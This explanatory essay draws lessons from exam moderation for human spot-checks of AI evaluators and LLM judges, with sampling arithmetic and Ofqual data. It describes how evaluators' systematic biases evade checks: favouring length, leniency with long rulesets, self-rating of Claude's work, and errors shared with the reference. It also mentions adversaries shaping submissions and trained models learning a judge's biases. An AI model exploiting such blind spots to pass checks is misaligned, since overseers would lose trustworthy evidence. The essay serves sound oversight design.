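# What exam moderation teaches about human spot-checks of AI evaluators

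## Exam marking, moderation and AI evaluators

In school examinations, moderation is a check on the marks that teachers give their own students. An outside expert re-marks a sample of a school's work. If the school's marking is too generous or too severe, the exam board adjusts the marks of all the school's candidates, including those whose work nobody outside the school has read. Exam boards, also called awarding bodies, set exams, organise the marking and issue results. Moderation is one of the checks they use to hold thousands of markers to one standard with few expert hours.

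AI systems now mark tests, grade the answers of other AI systems and rate research. An AI evaluator here means an AI system that judges a piece of work by giving a mark, a grade, a pass or fail, or a preference between answers. A spot-check is a human's own judgement of a small share of those decisions, made to find out whether the rest can be trusted. If a person can check perhaps 1% of the decisions, what must she do with that 1% to be able to say whether the other 99% stand? Awarding bodies have long experience with a version of this question, though mostly with markers who were trying to get it right and students who could not talk to the markers.

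### An exam answer, from desk to grade

A student in England who answers a history question in a GCSE or A level, the exams most students there sit at about 16 and 18, probably writes the answer by hand. Williamson notes in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a 2026 working paper from the exams regulator Ofqual, that few of these exams take place on screen, although examiners often mark scanned copies on screen. Awarding bodies typically split scripts into individual questions, and one examiner marks many students' answers to the same question, according to *How GCSE and A level grading works* (2025), a guide for teachers. Several people may therefore mark parts of one student's paper without any of them reading the whole.

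Ofqual's *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026) describes examiners as mostly current or former teachers, with an average of 20 years' teaching and 10 years' examining experience. The awarding body recruits and pays them, and they do not know the student's name or school. OCR, one of the awarding bodies, uses more than 14,000 examiners, in teams that rank from examiners up through team leaders and senior team leaders to a principal examiner.

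A few days after the exam, OCR's senior examiners meet and all mark the same set of scripts to make sure they share a standard before anyone else applies it. The other examiners then go through standardisation, which is training on agreed examples so that everyone applies the mark scheme in the same way. JCQ, the awarding bodies' joint council, includes handling unexpected answers in this training and gives the lead examiner the final say on the standard. Examiners can start only once they have shown that they can mark a sample of real answers to that standard.

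Checking continues during marking. For on-screen marking, most awarding bodies use seeds, which are answers for which senior examiners have already fixed a mark (the definitive mark). They put these in an examiner's queue without the examiner knowing. An examiner whose marks differ too much from the definitive marks may have to stop and retrain, and the awarding body may recheck their earlier work. On paper, examiners send samples of their marking to a senior colleague. Cambridge Assessment's *A simple guide to marking and grading* describes a chain in which team leaders review each marker's sample and principal examiners check the team leaders. Team leaders also check a sample of the principal examiner's marking. If a marker or team leader proves inaccurate, someone else re-marks all of that person's scripts. Checks spread over the whole marking period can also detect drift, a change in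 a marker's standard over time, which a test on the first day would miss.

Still, only one person marks the typical answer. Williamson explains that marking has to fit a short period and a budget, and that awarding bodies do not consider it feasible to mark every script twice. A second marker is unlikely to look at the student's history answer unless a quality check selects it or someone queries the result.

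Senior examiners set the grade boundaries, the lowest marks that earn each grade, after all or nearly all the marking is complete. The whole process runs from June to August, according to the timeline in Ofqual's *How grades are set*.

### A piece of coursework

The same student may also hand in coursework, such as an investigation written over several weeks. Sometimes the awarding body sends an examiner to mark it or has the school post it in, but often the student's own teacher marks it first. Awarding bodies call the school a centre, and it is responsible for entering the candidates and for the first marking of their coursework. All its teachers have to mark to the same standard, and the awarding body checks a sample to see whether that standard matches the one used across the country.

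Murchan, Shaw and Likhovtseva (2025), in *Policy and practice in relation to external moderation of school-based assessment*, compared how 13 examination systems moderate teachers' marking. High-stakes qualifications still use teacher marking because it can assess skills that a timed paper measures badly. But it can also be biased or unreliable, which matters most where the results decide who gets a scarce university place. Examination systems usually address this risk through moderation. Some adjust each school's coursework marks to fit its students' results in a common exam. In others, teachers meet and debate the marking until they agree on a shared standard.

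England's version is what Murchan and colleagues call moderation by inspection. A moderator re-marks the sample, and the awarding body compares the two sets of marks. It allows a tolerance, which is the largest difference it will treat as legitimate disagreement between two competent people. If the difference is within the tolerance, the centre's marks stand. Otherwise, the awarding body works out an adjustment from the sample and applies it to every candidate at the centre. Ofqual's chart *Moderation and Verification of centre assessment judgements* places all of this before results are issued. It contrasts moderation with verification, a looser arrangement for qualifications that people can take on demand. In verification, the awarding body samples only some groups of learners and may do so after issuing their results.

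Monitoring examiners and moderating teachers both rely on a senior person checking a sample, but they deal with different faults. A severe examiner marks one question for students across many centres and takes a mark or two from each, while a severe teacher may take marks from every piece of coursework in a single school. The teacher also knows the student, has taught the material and has some stake in the outcome, whereas the examiner does not know whose work it is. An awarding body can stop its own examiner partway through and give the scripts to a better one, but it cannot replace a school's teachers. The marking is over by the time a moderator sees the sample, so the only remedy left is to adjust the marks.

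### Random and systematic error

A marker's marks can differ from the definitive marks through random or systematic error. Random errors go in both directions and tend to cancel out over many answers. Systematic error repeats in one direction, either for all answers or for one kind of answer. An invented example shows why the distinction matters. It has five answers, each marked out of 20, and answers 2 and 5 are much longer than the others.

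| Answer | Definitive mark | Marker A | Marker B | Marker C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| 2 (long) | 11 | 10 | 10 | 14 |
| 3 | 12 | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| 4 | 15 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
| 5 (long) | 17 | 17 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 63 | 63 | 57 | 69 |

If we ignore whether their marks were too high or too low, each of the three markers is off by a total of 6 marks over the five answers, or an average of 1.2 marks per answer. A spot-checker who reported only that average could not tell the markers apart.

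Marker A's errors are random and add up to zero, so the total is exactly right. But random error blurs the differences between answers. Answers 1 and 2 now tie, as do answers 3 and 4, although the definitive marks separate each pair by three marks. Marker B is severe with everyone but keeps the five answers in the right order. If B had marked every student in the country, setting grade boundaries a little lower would repair most of the damage. If B marked only one school, its students would lose out to students elsewhere who wrote equally good answers. Marker C is accurate on short answers but gives three extra marks to long ones, which puts answer 2 above the more concise answer 3. Moving the grade boundaries cannot correct this, and C will favour long answers in the same way wherever C marks.

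The two kinds of error also grow at different rates as a paper gets longer. Marker A's errors have a standard deviation (the usual measure of scatter) of about 1.4 marks. Over a paper of *n* questions, independent errors of that size produce a typical error in the total of about 1.4 × √*n*, while a constant lean of 1.2 marks produces an error of 1.2 × *n*. That is about 4.5 marks against 12 for ten questions, and 14 against 120 for a hundred. Splitting each script between examiners helps because a student who gets a severe examiner on one question will probably get a lenient one on another, which makes the combined effect of their leanings more like random error. Coursework marked entirely by one teacher doesn't have this protection.

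Some common statistics are unaffected when a marker is too harsh or too lenient by the same amount for every student. Williamson explains that in classical test theory, reliability is the ratio of the variance in students' true scores to the variance in the marks they received. Taking one mark off every student changes neither variance, so a marker can be perfectly reliable in this sense while giving every student the wrong mark.

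Williamson also reports an observation by Newton, a scholar of assessment, that parents, students and the wider public tend to tolerate random error more readily than bias. Newton explains that a society which hands out opportunities by qualification has agreed to stop handing them out by bribery or family connection. Marks that seem to come from partiality or prejudice break that agreement, but random error does not, and Newton calls it, with some irony, "almost fair by definition". The argument fits marker C better than marker B, whose severity favours nobody if it applies to everyone. Random error can still harm a student, who may miss a university place by one mark. But the argument is a reason to spend scarce checking hours on systematic error first, as is the arithmetic above.

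### What AI evaluators do

Automated essay scoring is long established in the Graduate Record Examination, which American graduate schools use for admissions, and in the TOEFL test of English. Older systems measure features of an answer, such as its length or range of vocabulary, and combine them using a formula fitted to answers that people have already marked. A newer method gives a large language model the mark scheme and the answer and asks for a mark, without training the model on marked answers. In England, however, Ofqual's rules do not allow a student's mark to be decided solely by an AI system.

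Language models have random error, unlike older automated marking systems, which give the same answer the same mark every time. Williamson cites research in which the same input led to different outputs even under settings meant to prevent this. The companies that supply the models may also update them without announcing it, which gives an AI evaluator its own form of drift.

The second use is grading the output of AI models, a practice called "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, describe it as widely used for both evaluating and training models, and Lail (2026), in *An Empirical Investigation of Practical LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques on RewardBench 2*, adds that it is used to test finished applications. In training, the model produces answers, the judge scores them, and the training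 procedure adjusts the model to produce more of what scored well. A systematic error by the judge is more serious here because the model learns from it. If marker C were the judge, for example, the model would learn to write long answers.

Lail measured how often one such judge, built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, chose correctly on a standard test for judges. Adding criteria specific to each task raised accuracy by 3 percentage points. Combining several scorings raised it by 9.8 points, at five times the cost, and the two techniques together brought it to 83.6%. Averaging mainly reduces random error, so a gain of that size suggests that a good part of the judge's error was random. The judge still got about one decision in six wrong, and more averaging will not correct any of those errors that come from a consistent bias.

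AI evaluators do have consistent biases. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) lists those in Google's guidance: judges may favour longer answers, react to the order of the options, give too much weight to grammar and formatting, and score the output of related models more highly. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) reports another. AI evaluators judged whether a response broke a given rule, first with that rule alone and then with the same rule inside a longer set. In one case, a chatbot had encouraged a parent to give melatonin to a 10-year-old. Claude Haiku 5.5 decided that this broke a rule against regulated advice when it was given only that rule, but not when the rule was part of a long document. Almost all such inconsistencies were towards leniency, and in every model tested they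 became more frequent as the ruleset got longer. This error is systematic, and a spot-check that tested one rule at a time would miss it.

AI evaluators also rate research work. In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported the headline estimate of 26%. Anthropic based that estimate on ratings from its own models, so Claude models were judging how much of the work Claude had led. Google's warning about related models concerns judgements of output quality, which are not quite the same as judgements of who led the work. The warning does not show that the 26% is too high, but it is a reason to check for an overestimate first.

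People are unlikely to have time to check everything. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, estimated that even non-technical staff there would need half their working week to read all the output of their Claude agents. By August, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour worked by employees. Checking an evaluator takes longer than reading because the person must also judge the work, so 1% may be a generous allowance for human checks.

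With that allowance, she has to reach a verdict on decisions she will never see. She is better placed than a moderator in that an organisation can halt its AI evaluator at any moment, as an awarding body can halt an examiner. But one model often marks everything, so its biases do not average out as they can across a team of 14,000 examiners. Her verdict on the 99% also depends on the unseen decisions being like the ones she saw. Awarding bodies can usually ensure this by choosing the sample well. It is much harder to ensure when there is an adversary, meaning any person or AI system that shapes a submission to get a better judgement than the work deserves.

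## Setting the standard that checks are made against

When a spot-checker and an AI evaluator disagree about an answer, the checker may be wrong, or both marks may be defensible, even though it is natural to count the disagreement as the evaluator's mistake. Awarding bodies face the same problem when an examiner's mark differs from the definitive mark, so it matters who sets the definitive mark and how good it is.

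### Who fixes the definitive mark

Senior examiners set the definitive marks for seeds. *Marking consistency metrics* (Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, 2016) reports that one person or several may decide the mark, and that the principal examiner is often but not always involved. Awarding bodies keep no formal record of who decided the mark for each seed. The definitive mark also counts towards the student's result, so a wrong mark harms the student as well as distorting the check.

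Some awarding bodies also double-mark a random sample of longer answers, with two examiners marking each answer independently. Some of these bodies give the student the higher mark, unless the gap between the two exceeds the tolerance. Others always use a senior examiner as the second marker and let the senior mark stand, which treats any difference as the junior examiner's error.

The reasons for giving a senior examiner the last word are largely practical. Someone has to settle disputes, and the standard must exist on the first day, before ordinary examiners have produced any marks to average. It is easier to train thousands of people on one person's reading of the mark scheme than on an average, which comes without reasons. A principal examiner may also recognise a correct but unusual argument that most markers would miss, whereas an average would mostly reflect the markers who missed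 it.

Averaging reduces random error. If each marker's random error has a standard deviation of *s*, the average of *n* independent markers has a standard deviation of *s*/√*n*, so using four markers halves the error. Their average can therefore be more accurate than an expert who is better than any one of them. But averaging doesn't remove mistakes that all the markers share, and it works less well if they confer first. A senior group that agrees on a mark through discussion may end up with the opinion of its most senior member. If its members first mark separately, the group gets some of the benefit of averaging and can still discuss the hard cases.

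### One expert against many ordinary markers

Researchers at Cambridge compared the two approaches using 10,786 seed scripts from 724 OCR exam papers between 2015 and 2018. Each script had a definitive mark and marks from at least five ordinary examiners. The researchers tested how well each set of marks predicted students' results in other exams taken in the same session, since the more accurate set should predict them better. This let them compare the marks without assuming that the senior examiners were right.

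The average of the ordinary examiners' marks correlated slightly better with the other results than the definitive marks did, at 0.778 against 0.761 (1 would be a perfect match). The gap was only 0.005 in science and mathematics, but 0.027 in the group of subjects that included the humanities. When smaller groups of ordinary examiners were drawn at random, one examiner did worse than the definitive mark, two came close to it, and three or more did better. By this measure, a principal examiner is worth between two and three ordinary ones.

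Results in other subjects are an imperfect measure of the quality of a history answer. Ordinary examiners might respond more to general signs of ability, such as fluent writing, which would improve the prediction without making the history mark more accurate. The researchers thought it more likely that the averages were more accurate, even though they included marks from examiners whom OCR later stopped for poor marking. But all these examiners had gone through standardisation, so they had already learned the senior examiners' standard. The study is therefore good evidence for averaging the marks of trained examiners who share a mark scheme, but weaker evidence for doing without a senior examiner. The researchers proposed starting with definitive marks and overwriting them where ordinary examiners consistently disagree.

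An earlier Ofqual test seems to suggest the opposite. Dickens reported in *Half of English Literature exam papers not given 'correct' grade, Ofqual finds* that having two people mark every English exam would give the "correct" grade to only about one more student in 100. Adding a third marker after large disagreements would raise that to about four. On a 16-mark business studies question, double marking lowered the chance of a correct grade by about 2 percentage points.

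If "correct" meant the grade that follows from the definitive marks, as it does elsewhere in Ofqual's work, this test could never have shown that an average mark was more accurate than a senior examiner's, because any departure from the senior mark would have counted as an error. Ofqual also objected that the system with a third marker would need at least 2.5 times as many markers. That is a strong objection to marking every script several times, but a weak one if only a few hundred reference answers need it.

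### How often examiners match the definitive mark

Ofqual's 2016 study used marking data from four awarding bodies. It covered 433 components (usually one exam paper each) and 66.7 million marked answers, including about 11.8 million seeds and 600,000 double-marked answers. Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira's 2018 update of *Marking consistency metrics* used 453 components and 16.2 million seeds from summer 2017.

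In physics, where most questions carry few marks and have an objectively correct answer, examiners gave exactly the definitive mark to 94.7% of the 2015 seeds. Of the remaining marks, 59,683 were too severe and 56,758 too generous. Dickens reported that agreement per question in English was only 50%.

Estimating how often students get the definitive grade is harder because different examiners mark different questions, and no student's whole exam serves as a seed. Rhead and colleagues therefore built the estimate from single questions. For each question, they took the average gap between the examiners' marks and the definitive mark, and the variance of that gap. They added these up over the whole exam, assuming that errors on different questions are independent, and treated the total error as following a bell curve. For each total mark, they then calculated how likely the error was to move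 a student across a grade boundary, and averaged these chances over the marks that students received.

The thresholds that they published imply these averages for single papers:

| Subject | Papers | Average chance of the definitive grade on one paper |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 60 | 87.5% |
| Chemistry | 37 | 86.1% |
| Physics | 45 | 80.5% |
| Biology | 39 | 79.2% |
| French | 14 | 74.1% |
| Geography | 31 | 60.2% |
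| Economics | 19 | 58.0% |
| English literature | 27 | 51.0% |
| History | 64 | 50.9% |
| English language and literature | 11 | 44.6% |

The chance of receiving the definitive grade is higher over a whole qualification because errors on different papers partly cancel and the grades span more marks. It ranges from 96% in mathematics to 52% in English language and literature, although the study had complete data for only three qualifications in that subject. In every qualification, the chance of receiving a grade within one of the definitive grade was above 95%.

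These figures depend on the exam's design as well as its marking. Suppose total marks scatter around the definitive total with a standard deviation of 4, and students are evenly spread across the mark range. About 61% of students get the definitive grade if each grade spans 8 marks, and about 80% do if each spans 16, even though the marking is the same. A subject can therefore have a low figure partly because its papers don't spread students out enough to allow wide grades.

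Computers, not examiners, marked 54.5 million of the 66.7 million answers in the 2016 data, mainly for multiple-choice questions and others with very short answers. The data showed no discrepancy between the first and final mark for any of these answers, and Rhead and colleagues treated them as perfectly accurate. But every other answer had marks from at least two examiners, while these had none, so the absence of discrepancies does not show that anyone had looked for errors. The assumption is reasonable for multiple choice, but a wrong answer key would leave no discrepancy, and neither would a list of accepted answers that omitted a correct one-word answer. Rhead and colleagues listed the assumption for further work.

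Treating unchecked answers as accurate can hide poor marking elsewhere. If examiners had matched the definitive mark on 80% of the other 12.2 million answers, pooling all the answers would have given an agreement rate of 96%. Ofqual did not report such a pooled figure, but an organisation using an AI evaluator could easily do so by counting every unchallenged decision as correct.

### Are 40% of grades wrong?

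The 2018 figures led to headlines that up to 40% of grades were wrong. Sherwood made a more careful estimate in *1 school exam grade in 4 is wrong. Does this matter?* He read from Ofqual's chart that students had a 74% chance of receiving the definitive grade in economics and a 56% chance in history. He then averaged the chart's 14 subjects, weighted by number of students, and got about 75%, which means about one grade in four was wrong.

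Ofqual replied that a mark can differ from the definitive mark without being wrong. Tes' *Need to know* (2018) gives the example of a sociology answer with a definitive mark of 18 out of 25, where an examiner might also be able to justify 17 or 19. The analysis could not separate these differences from unacceptable errors, because awarding bodies' systems store only one definitive mark per answer, not the other legitimate marks.

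This is a good objection to the word "wrong", but it doesn't answer Sherwood's main complaint. He accepts that markers can legitimately differ, but objects that a student's grade then depends on who marked the script. If the grade boundary is 18, a student given a defensible 17 still gets the lower grade. The 52% for English language and literature means that, by Ofqual's estimate, 48% of students got a different grade from the one the senior examiners' marks would have given them, whether through error or legitimate disagreement.

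The estimate could also be too low or too high. Counting other legitimate marks as correct would raise it. But examiners may remember a seed they have seen before, or may have helped to set its mark, and either would make the marking look more consistent than it is. Seeds also tend to be clearer than ordinary answers. In *Marking consistency studies*, Holmes, Morin and colleagues had up to eight examiners per paper mark the same 100 scripts, which were closer to a random selection than the seeds were. On papers that also appeared in the seed data, the examiners' marks were 36% more spread out around the principal examiner's than the seeds had suggested. Part of the difference may have arisen because the marks affected no student and nobody monitored the examiners. Holmes and colleagues suspected that the true spread was between the two figures.

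In a 2025 letter to a member of parliament, Ofqual maintained that marking is generally good and comparable with that in other countries. Sherwood (2025), in *What Ofqual's new exam data reveals about grading errors*, pointed out that reviewers had changed 38.8% of the marks they looked at after that summer's exams. But students and schools decide which results to challenge, and they have most reason to challenge the ones that look wrong, so the 38.8% is weak evidence about the 97% of marks that nobody reviewed.

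### When the reference is at fault

Holmes and colleagues also found cases where the senior examiner may have been the outlier. On an OCR history paper for the AS level, a qualification usually taken at 17, the five other examiners' marks were higher than the principal examiner's by an average of 11.2% of the paper's total. Compared with the median mark of the whole group, including the principal examiner, the average difference was only −0.4%. Whether an awarding body would conclude that the five examiners were lenient or that the principal examiner was severe depends on which marks it uses as the standard.

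The median can't show which is right, because it comes from the same examiners' marks and will nearly always be close to most of them. The group may have misunderstood the standard, or the principal examiner's own standard may have drifted, since the exercise took place about eight months after the original marking. Only fresh markers, or a close look at the reasons for the marks, could show which happened.

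A faulty reference adds noise to a check and can also rank the worse of two evaluators higher. In an invented example, two AI evaluators each mark the same 1,000 answers pass or fail, and the reference is the marking of an examiner who gets 100 of them wrong. Evaluator D makes 50 mistakes, unrelated to the examiner's. Evaluator E, which learned from the examiner's past marking, makes 110 mistakes, 80 of them on answers the examiner also got wrong.

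| | Evaluator D | Evaluator E |
|---|---|---|
| Actual mistakes | 50 | 110 |
| Mistakes shared with the examiner | 5 | 80 |
| Disagreements with the examiner | 140 | 50 |
| Apparent accuracy | 86% | 95% |
| Actual accuracy | 95% | 89% |

D disagrees with the examiner 140 times and is right in 95 of those cases. E makes more than twice as many mistakes as D but looks much better because most of its mistakes match the examiner's. Sending the disagreements to a panel of experts doesn't fix this. Even a panel that never errs will find 45 mistakes by D and only 30 by E, because it never sees the 80 mistakes that E shares with the examiner. To find such mistakes, someone has to re-mark a sample of the decisions on which the evaluator and the reference agree.

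E's advantage is a realistic worry. Williamson notes that AI systems trained or fine-tuned on marked answers can learn the markers' biases. If senior examiners gave extra marks to long answers, as marker C did earlier, an AI system trained on their marks would probably do the same, and a check against their marks would not reveal the bias. A language model that works only from instructions doesn't learn from their marks, but its other training data may have given it a similar bias. For this reason, under the guidance Williamson reviews, agreement with human marks is not sufficient evidence that an automated marker is valid. The quality of the human marking often limits how strong the case for the automated marker can be.

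### Reference marks for AI checks

For open-ended work, a single person's mark is a weak standard for checking an AI evaluator. The Cambridge result suggests using at least three trained people who mark independently. Without a shared mark scheme, three may not be enough, and exam data can't show how many such people would equal an expert. Where answers are clearly right or wrong, a good answer key and one competent checker are usually enough, since averaging marks added very little in science and mathematics. Three copies of the same AI model would not count as three markers, because they would share systematic errors.

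A budget of 300 human judgements can cover 300 answers marked once or 100 answers marked three times. Marking each answer three times is worthwhile for seeds, which are reused as the standard, and for any decision that depends on whether a particular mark is wrong. For estimating how severe or lenient the evaluator is on average, 300 answers marked once are better, because the human markers' random errors also average out across answers. Several people should share those 300, or one person's severity becomes the standard. A sensible compromise is to have most of the sample marked once and a random part of it marked three times.

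Reference markers should also write down their reasons before they confer. The reasons help show whether a disagreement comes from a slip, such as a missed paragraph, or from two readings of the same criterion. They also give someone grounds to overturn a senior marker's decision. The Cambridge researchers noted that principal examiners can be unwilling to change a definitive mark when asked to review it. If two marks are both well reasoned, the record can list both as acceptable, and checkers need not count either against the evaluator.

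The triple-marked answers also show how much people disagree with each other, and an evaluator's score is hard to interpret without that baseline. Suppose each human marker's random error has a standard deviation of 2 marks, the evaluator's has a standard deviation of 1, and all the errors are independent. The variances then add, so the difference between two people's marks has a variance of 4 + 4 = 8, and the difference between the evaluator's mark and a person's has a variance of 1 + 4 = 5. A checker who knows only the 5 might attribute all of it to the evaluator. If she also knows the 8, she can halve it to get one person's variance, 4, and subtract that from 5 to get the evaluator's, 1.

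The subtraction fails if the evaluator shares the human markers' errors. Shared errors cancel when the checker compares the two marks, so the evaluator looks more accurate than it is. Variance also misses a consistent tendency to mark too high or too low, which the checker has to measure separately by averaging the gaps between the marks. The guidelines that Williamson reviews include a similar comparison, which checks whether a person and the machine agree less than two people do. They also warn that disagreement with the machine is not equivalent to disagreement between people, since the machine may differ from people systematically.

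Judges of AI output need the same baseline. Lail's best judge agreed with the benchmark 83.6% of the time. If two careful people would agree on about 85% of those choices, the judge's score is close to the highest the benchmark can measure. But if they would agree on 98%, most of the judge's disagreements with the benchmark are mistakes by the judge.

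## Choosing which decisions to check

An awarding body can't find a faulty decision that nobody re-marks, even if its reference marks are excellent. The way it chooses what to check therefore determines which faults it can find.

### Moderation samples

The number of coursework pieces a moderator asks for depends on how many candidates the centre has. The awarding bodies share one scale, which appears in *Moderation and regression* (2026), published by Cambridge OCR (formerly OCR).

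| Candidates at the centre | Pieces in the sample | Share of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 15 | All | 100% |
| 16–100 | 15 | 94% down to 15% |
| 101–200 | 20 | 20% down to 10% |
| More than 200 | 25 | 12% or less |

Pearson, another awarding body, moved A level History to this scale only in June 2026. Under its old rules, a centre with 50 candidates sent 10 pieces. According to its *Important changes to mark and sample submission for A level History NEA* (2026), Pearson increased the sample because moderators sometimes had to ask for more work late in the season, when schools were busy.

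The awarding body usually draws the sample after the centre has submitted all its marks, and Pearson adopted this order for A level History in 2026. A teacher who knew which pieces a moderator would read could mark those more carefully than the rest. For the same reason, an AI evaluator's decisions should be final before anyone samples them.

The sample is random but has to cover the range of marks. Some work goes to the moderator even if it isn't drawn. Under JCQ's *Instructions for conducting non-examination assessments* (2026), if a teacher has had to mark a relative's or close friend's work, the centre must declare it and send that candidate's work. This is a sensible precaution, but these extra pieces are a poor guide to how the centre marked everyone else.

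Moderators don't always read the whole sample. Under Pearson's *Coursework Moderation of Internal Components and Mark Adjustments* (2022), they start with six pieces. If all six marks are within tolerance, the moderator stops and the centre's marks stand; otherwise, the moderator reads the rest of the sample. In OxfordAQA's *Moderation of Centre Assessed work* (2025), the amount of further reading depends on how the centre's marks differ from the moderator's. If a centre is consistently generous, even by a lot, a few pieces are enough to work out a fair adjustment. If its marking is erratic, the moderator has to read the full sample, and occasionally every student's work.

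Staged reading works well when a teacher's whole standard is wrong, because almost any piece will show it. It is much less likely to catch a few bad mistakes among otherwise sound marks, and it can miss a small but consistent bias. In one of Pearson's worked examples, the tolerance is 2 marks and the moderator's marks for the six pieces are lower than the centre's by 2, 2, 2, 0, 1 and 0. The centre is too generous by 1.2 marks on average, but no difference exceeds 2, so the moderator stops reading there.

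### Seeds and random double marking

According to Rhead and colleagues, seeds typically make up about 5% of an examiner's queue, or 25 in an allocation of 500 answers. Because each seed already has a definitive mark, the awarding body gets a result at once, while the examiner is still working. It can also give the same seed to many examiners and compare their marks directly.

Senior examiners choose the seeds, often as clear examples of a particular mark, so seeds only show how an examiner handles the kinds of answer that the senior examiners thought to include. If the seeds for a 10-mark question all deserve between 3 and 7 marks, they don't show how the examiner would mark a brilliant answer or a worthless one. Rhead and colleagues recommended choosing seeds from the whole mark range, including zero and full marks.

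Repeating a seed can be informative with a human examiner, who may give it a different mark the second time. A machine that follows fixed rules will give the same answer the same mark every time, so once it has marked a seed correctly, repeating that seed adds almost no information about its accuracy. The repeats can only reveal that something has changed, such as the software or the data it receives. A fixed set of seeds is therefore an easy test to run after every update, but a poor way to look for faults that were there from the start. Language models vary from run to run, so repeating a seed does measure their random error, but the checker needs more seeds to learn how they would mark other answers.

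Random double marking avoids the need to choose which answers to check, so it uses ordinary answers, including ones that no senior examiner anticipated. But when two examiners of equal rank disagree, their marks don't show which of them is wrong, and when both make the same mistake, their marks don't reveal it.

*Identifying Errant Markers* (Pinot de Moira, 2010) simulated both methods for a 27-mark GCSE English essay question. Pinot de Moira created simulated examiners, who each marked 500 essays, by drawing at random from real differences between examiners' marks and a senior examiner's. The simulated check flagged an examiner when a set number of the checked essays were out by more than a set number of marks.

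| Rule for flagging an examiner | Essays checked | Chance with seeds | Chance with double marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 essay out by more than 4 marks | 5 | 70% | 88% |
| 1 essay out by more than 6 marks | 5 | 18% | 68% |
| 3 essays out by more than 6 marks | 25 | 15% | 94% |
| 3 essays out by more than 6 marks | 50 | 73% | Nearly 100% |

Double marking appears far more sensitive largely because the second examiner's errors add to the gap between the two marks. When Pinot de Moira doubled the allowed difference between two ordinary examiners from 4 marks to 8, five checks flagged only 39% of examiners, against 70% with seeds. The simulation also drew every examiner's errors from the same pool. Its figures therefore show how often each rule would flag a typical examiner, not how well it would separate bad examiners from good ones, and a rule that flags 88% of typical examiners would be useless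 in practice.

Her other main finding was that checking a sample does little to improve the marks directly. If a senior examiner corrects every fault in a random 5% of the answers, about 95% of the faults remain. The benefit comes from what the awarding body does next, such as retraining the examiner or having someone else re-mark the work. Likewise, correcting the few errors found in a spot-check of an AI evaluator hardly changes the overall results, and the check is valuable for what people can learn from it about the decisions nobody read.

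### The chance of catching a faulty decision

Suppose that a share *p* of all decisions is faulty and a checker draws *n* of them at random. The chance that any one draw is sound is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all of them are sound is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of drawing at least one faulty decision is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

This formula comes close to Pinot de Moira's first result. About 22% of the simulated marks differed from the senior examiner's by more than 4, so the formula gives five checks a 71% chance (1 − 0.78⁵) of including at least one of them. Her simulation gave 70%.

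The formula assumes that each draw leaves the share of faulty decisions unchanged, which is nearly true for a large collection but not for one school. For example, a school might have 60 candidates, 3 of whom have badly wrong marks, and a random sample might include 15 of the 60. The chance that the first of the three is among the 45 left out is 45/60. If it is, the chance that the second is also left out is 44/59, and if both are, the chance for the third is 43/58. Multiplying these gives a 41% chance of missing all three, so the sample has a 59% chance of including at least one.

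But the moderator may read only six pieces at first. The chance of missing all three mistakes is then 54/60 × 53/59 × 52/58, or 72%, which leaves a 28% chance of catching at least one. If the first six pieces include none of the three and the other marks are sound, the moderator stops without reading the remaining nine pieces in the sample. Pearson's first six include the highest-marked and lowest-marked work, so if the three mistakes lie between those, only four random draws can find them, and the chance falls to 20%. To be 95% sure of including at least one of the three, a moderator would have to read 38 of the 60 pieces.

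For large collections, the formula also gives the number of checks needed for a 95% chance. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* to 0.05 and solving shows that *n* is about 3/*p* when *p* is small.

| Share of decisions that are faulty | Checks for a 95% chance of including one | Chance that 300 checks include one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (1 in 20) | 59 | Over 99.9% |
| 1% (1 in 100) | 299 | 95% |
| 0.1% (1 in 1,000) | 2,995 | 26% |
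| 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 29,956 | 3% |

The chance that a sample includes a fault depends on how common the fault is and how many decisions are checked, not on the total number of decisions. A person who checks 1% of an AI evaluator's work makes 10 checks if there are 1,000 decisions and 10,000 checks if there are a million. If a fault affects 1 in 100 decisions, the 10 checks would include it only about 10% of the time, while the 10,000 would almost certainly include it. Setting a number of checks is therefore more useful than setting a percentage.

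By the same arithmetic, if *n* random checks find no faults, the 95% upper limit on the share of faulty decisions is about 3/*n*. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug companies use this "rule of 3" for side effects that nobody in a trial experienced. For an AI evaluator, 300 random checks that find no faults are compatible with a fault rate of up to about 1%, or 10,000 faulty decisions in a million.

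All these figures assume that the checker recognises every fault she sees. If she recognises only a share *d* of them, *p* becomes *p* × *d*, so a checker who notices half the faults needs about twice as many checks.

### The IELTS marking failure

People take IELTS, the International English Language Testing System, to qualify for university places, jobs and visas. Cambridge English is the awarding body that runs it. Trained examiners mark the Writing and Speaking parts, and a computer marks Listening and Reading by comparing each answer with a key set by human experts. Ofqual's *Notice of a Monetary Penalty in respect of Cambridge English* (2026) describes the computer marking as rule-based, with no machine learning. Rhead and colleagues had assumed that marking of this kind was perfectly accurate.

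Between August 2023 and September 2025, two faults caused a computer to mark some answers incorrectly in on-screen tests. The errors affected four types of "Gap Match" question, in which candidates choose words from a list to complete sentences. The first fault arose when data passed between two systems. One held the test content and sent the candidates' answers and the answer keys to the other, which marked the answers and sent back the marks. Some keys arrived in the wrong order, so the computer rejected correct answers and accepted wrong ones. The second fault was that the computer should have ignored accents, umlauts and other diacritics, but in some circumstances they caused it to give an otherwise correct answer 0 instead of 1.

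| IELTS tests, 24 August 2023 to 4 September 2025 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All tests processed | 7,786,614 | 100% |
| Tests with a wrong mark | 93,865 | 1.21% |
| Tests with a wrong result for a part or overall | 63,216 | 0.81% |
| Tests with a wrong overall score | 21,717 | 0.28% |

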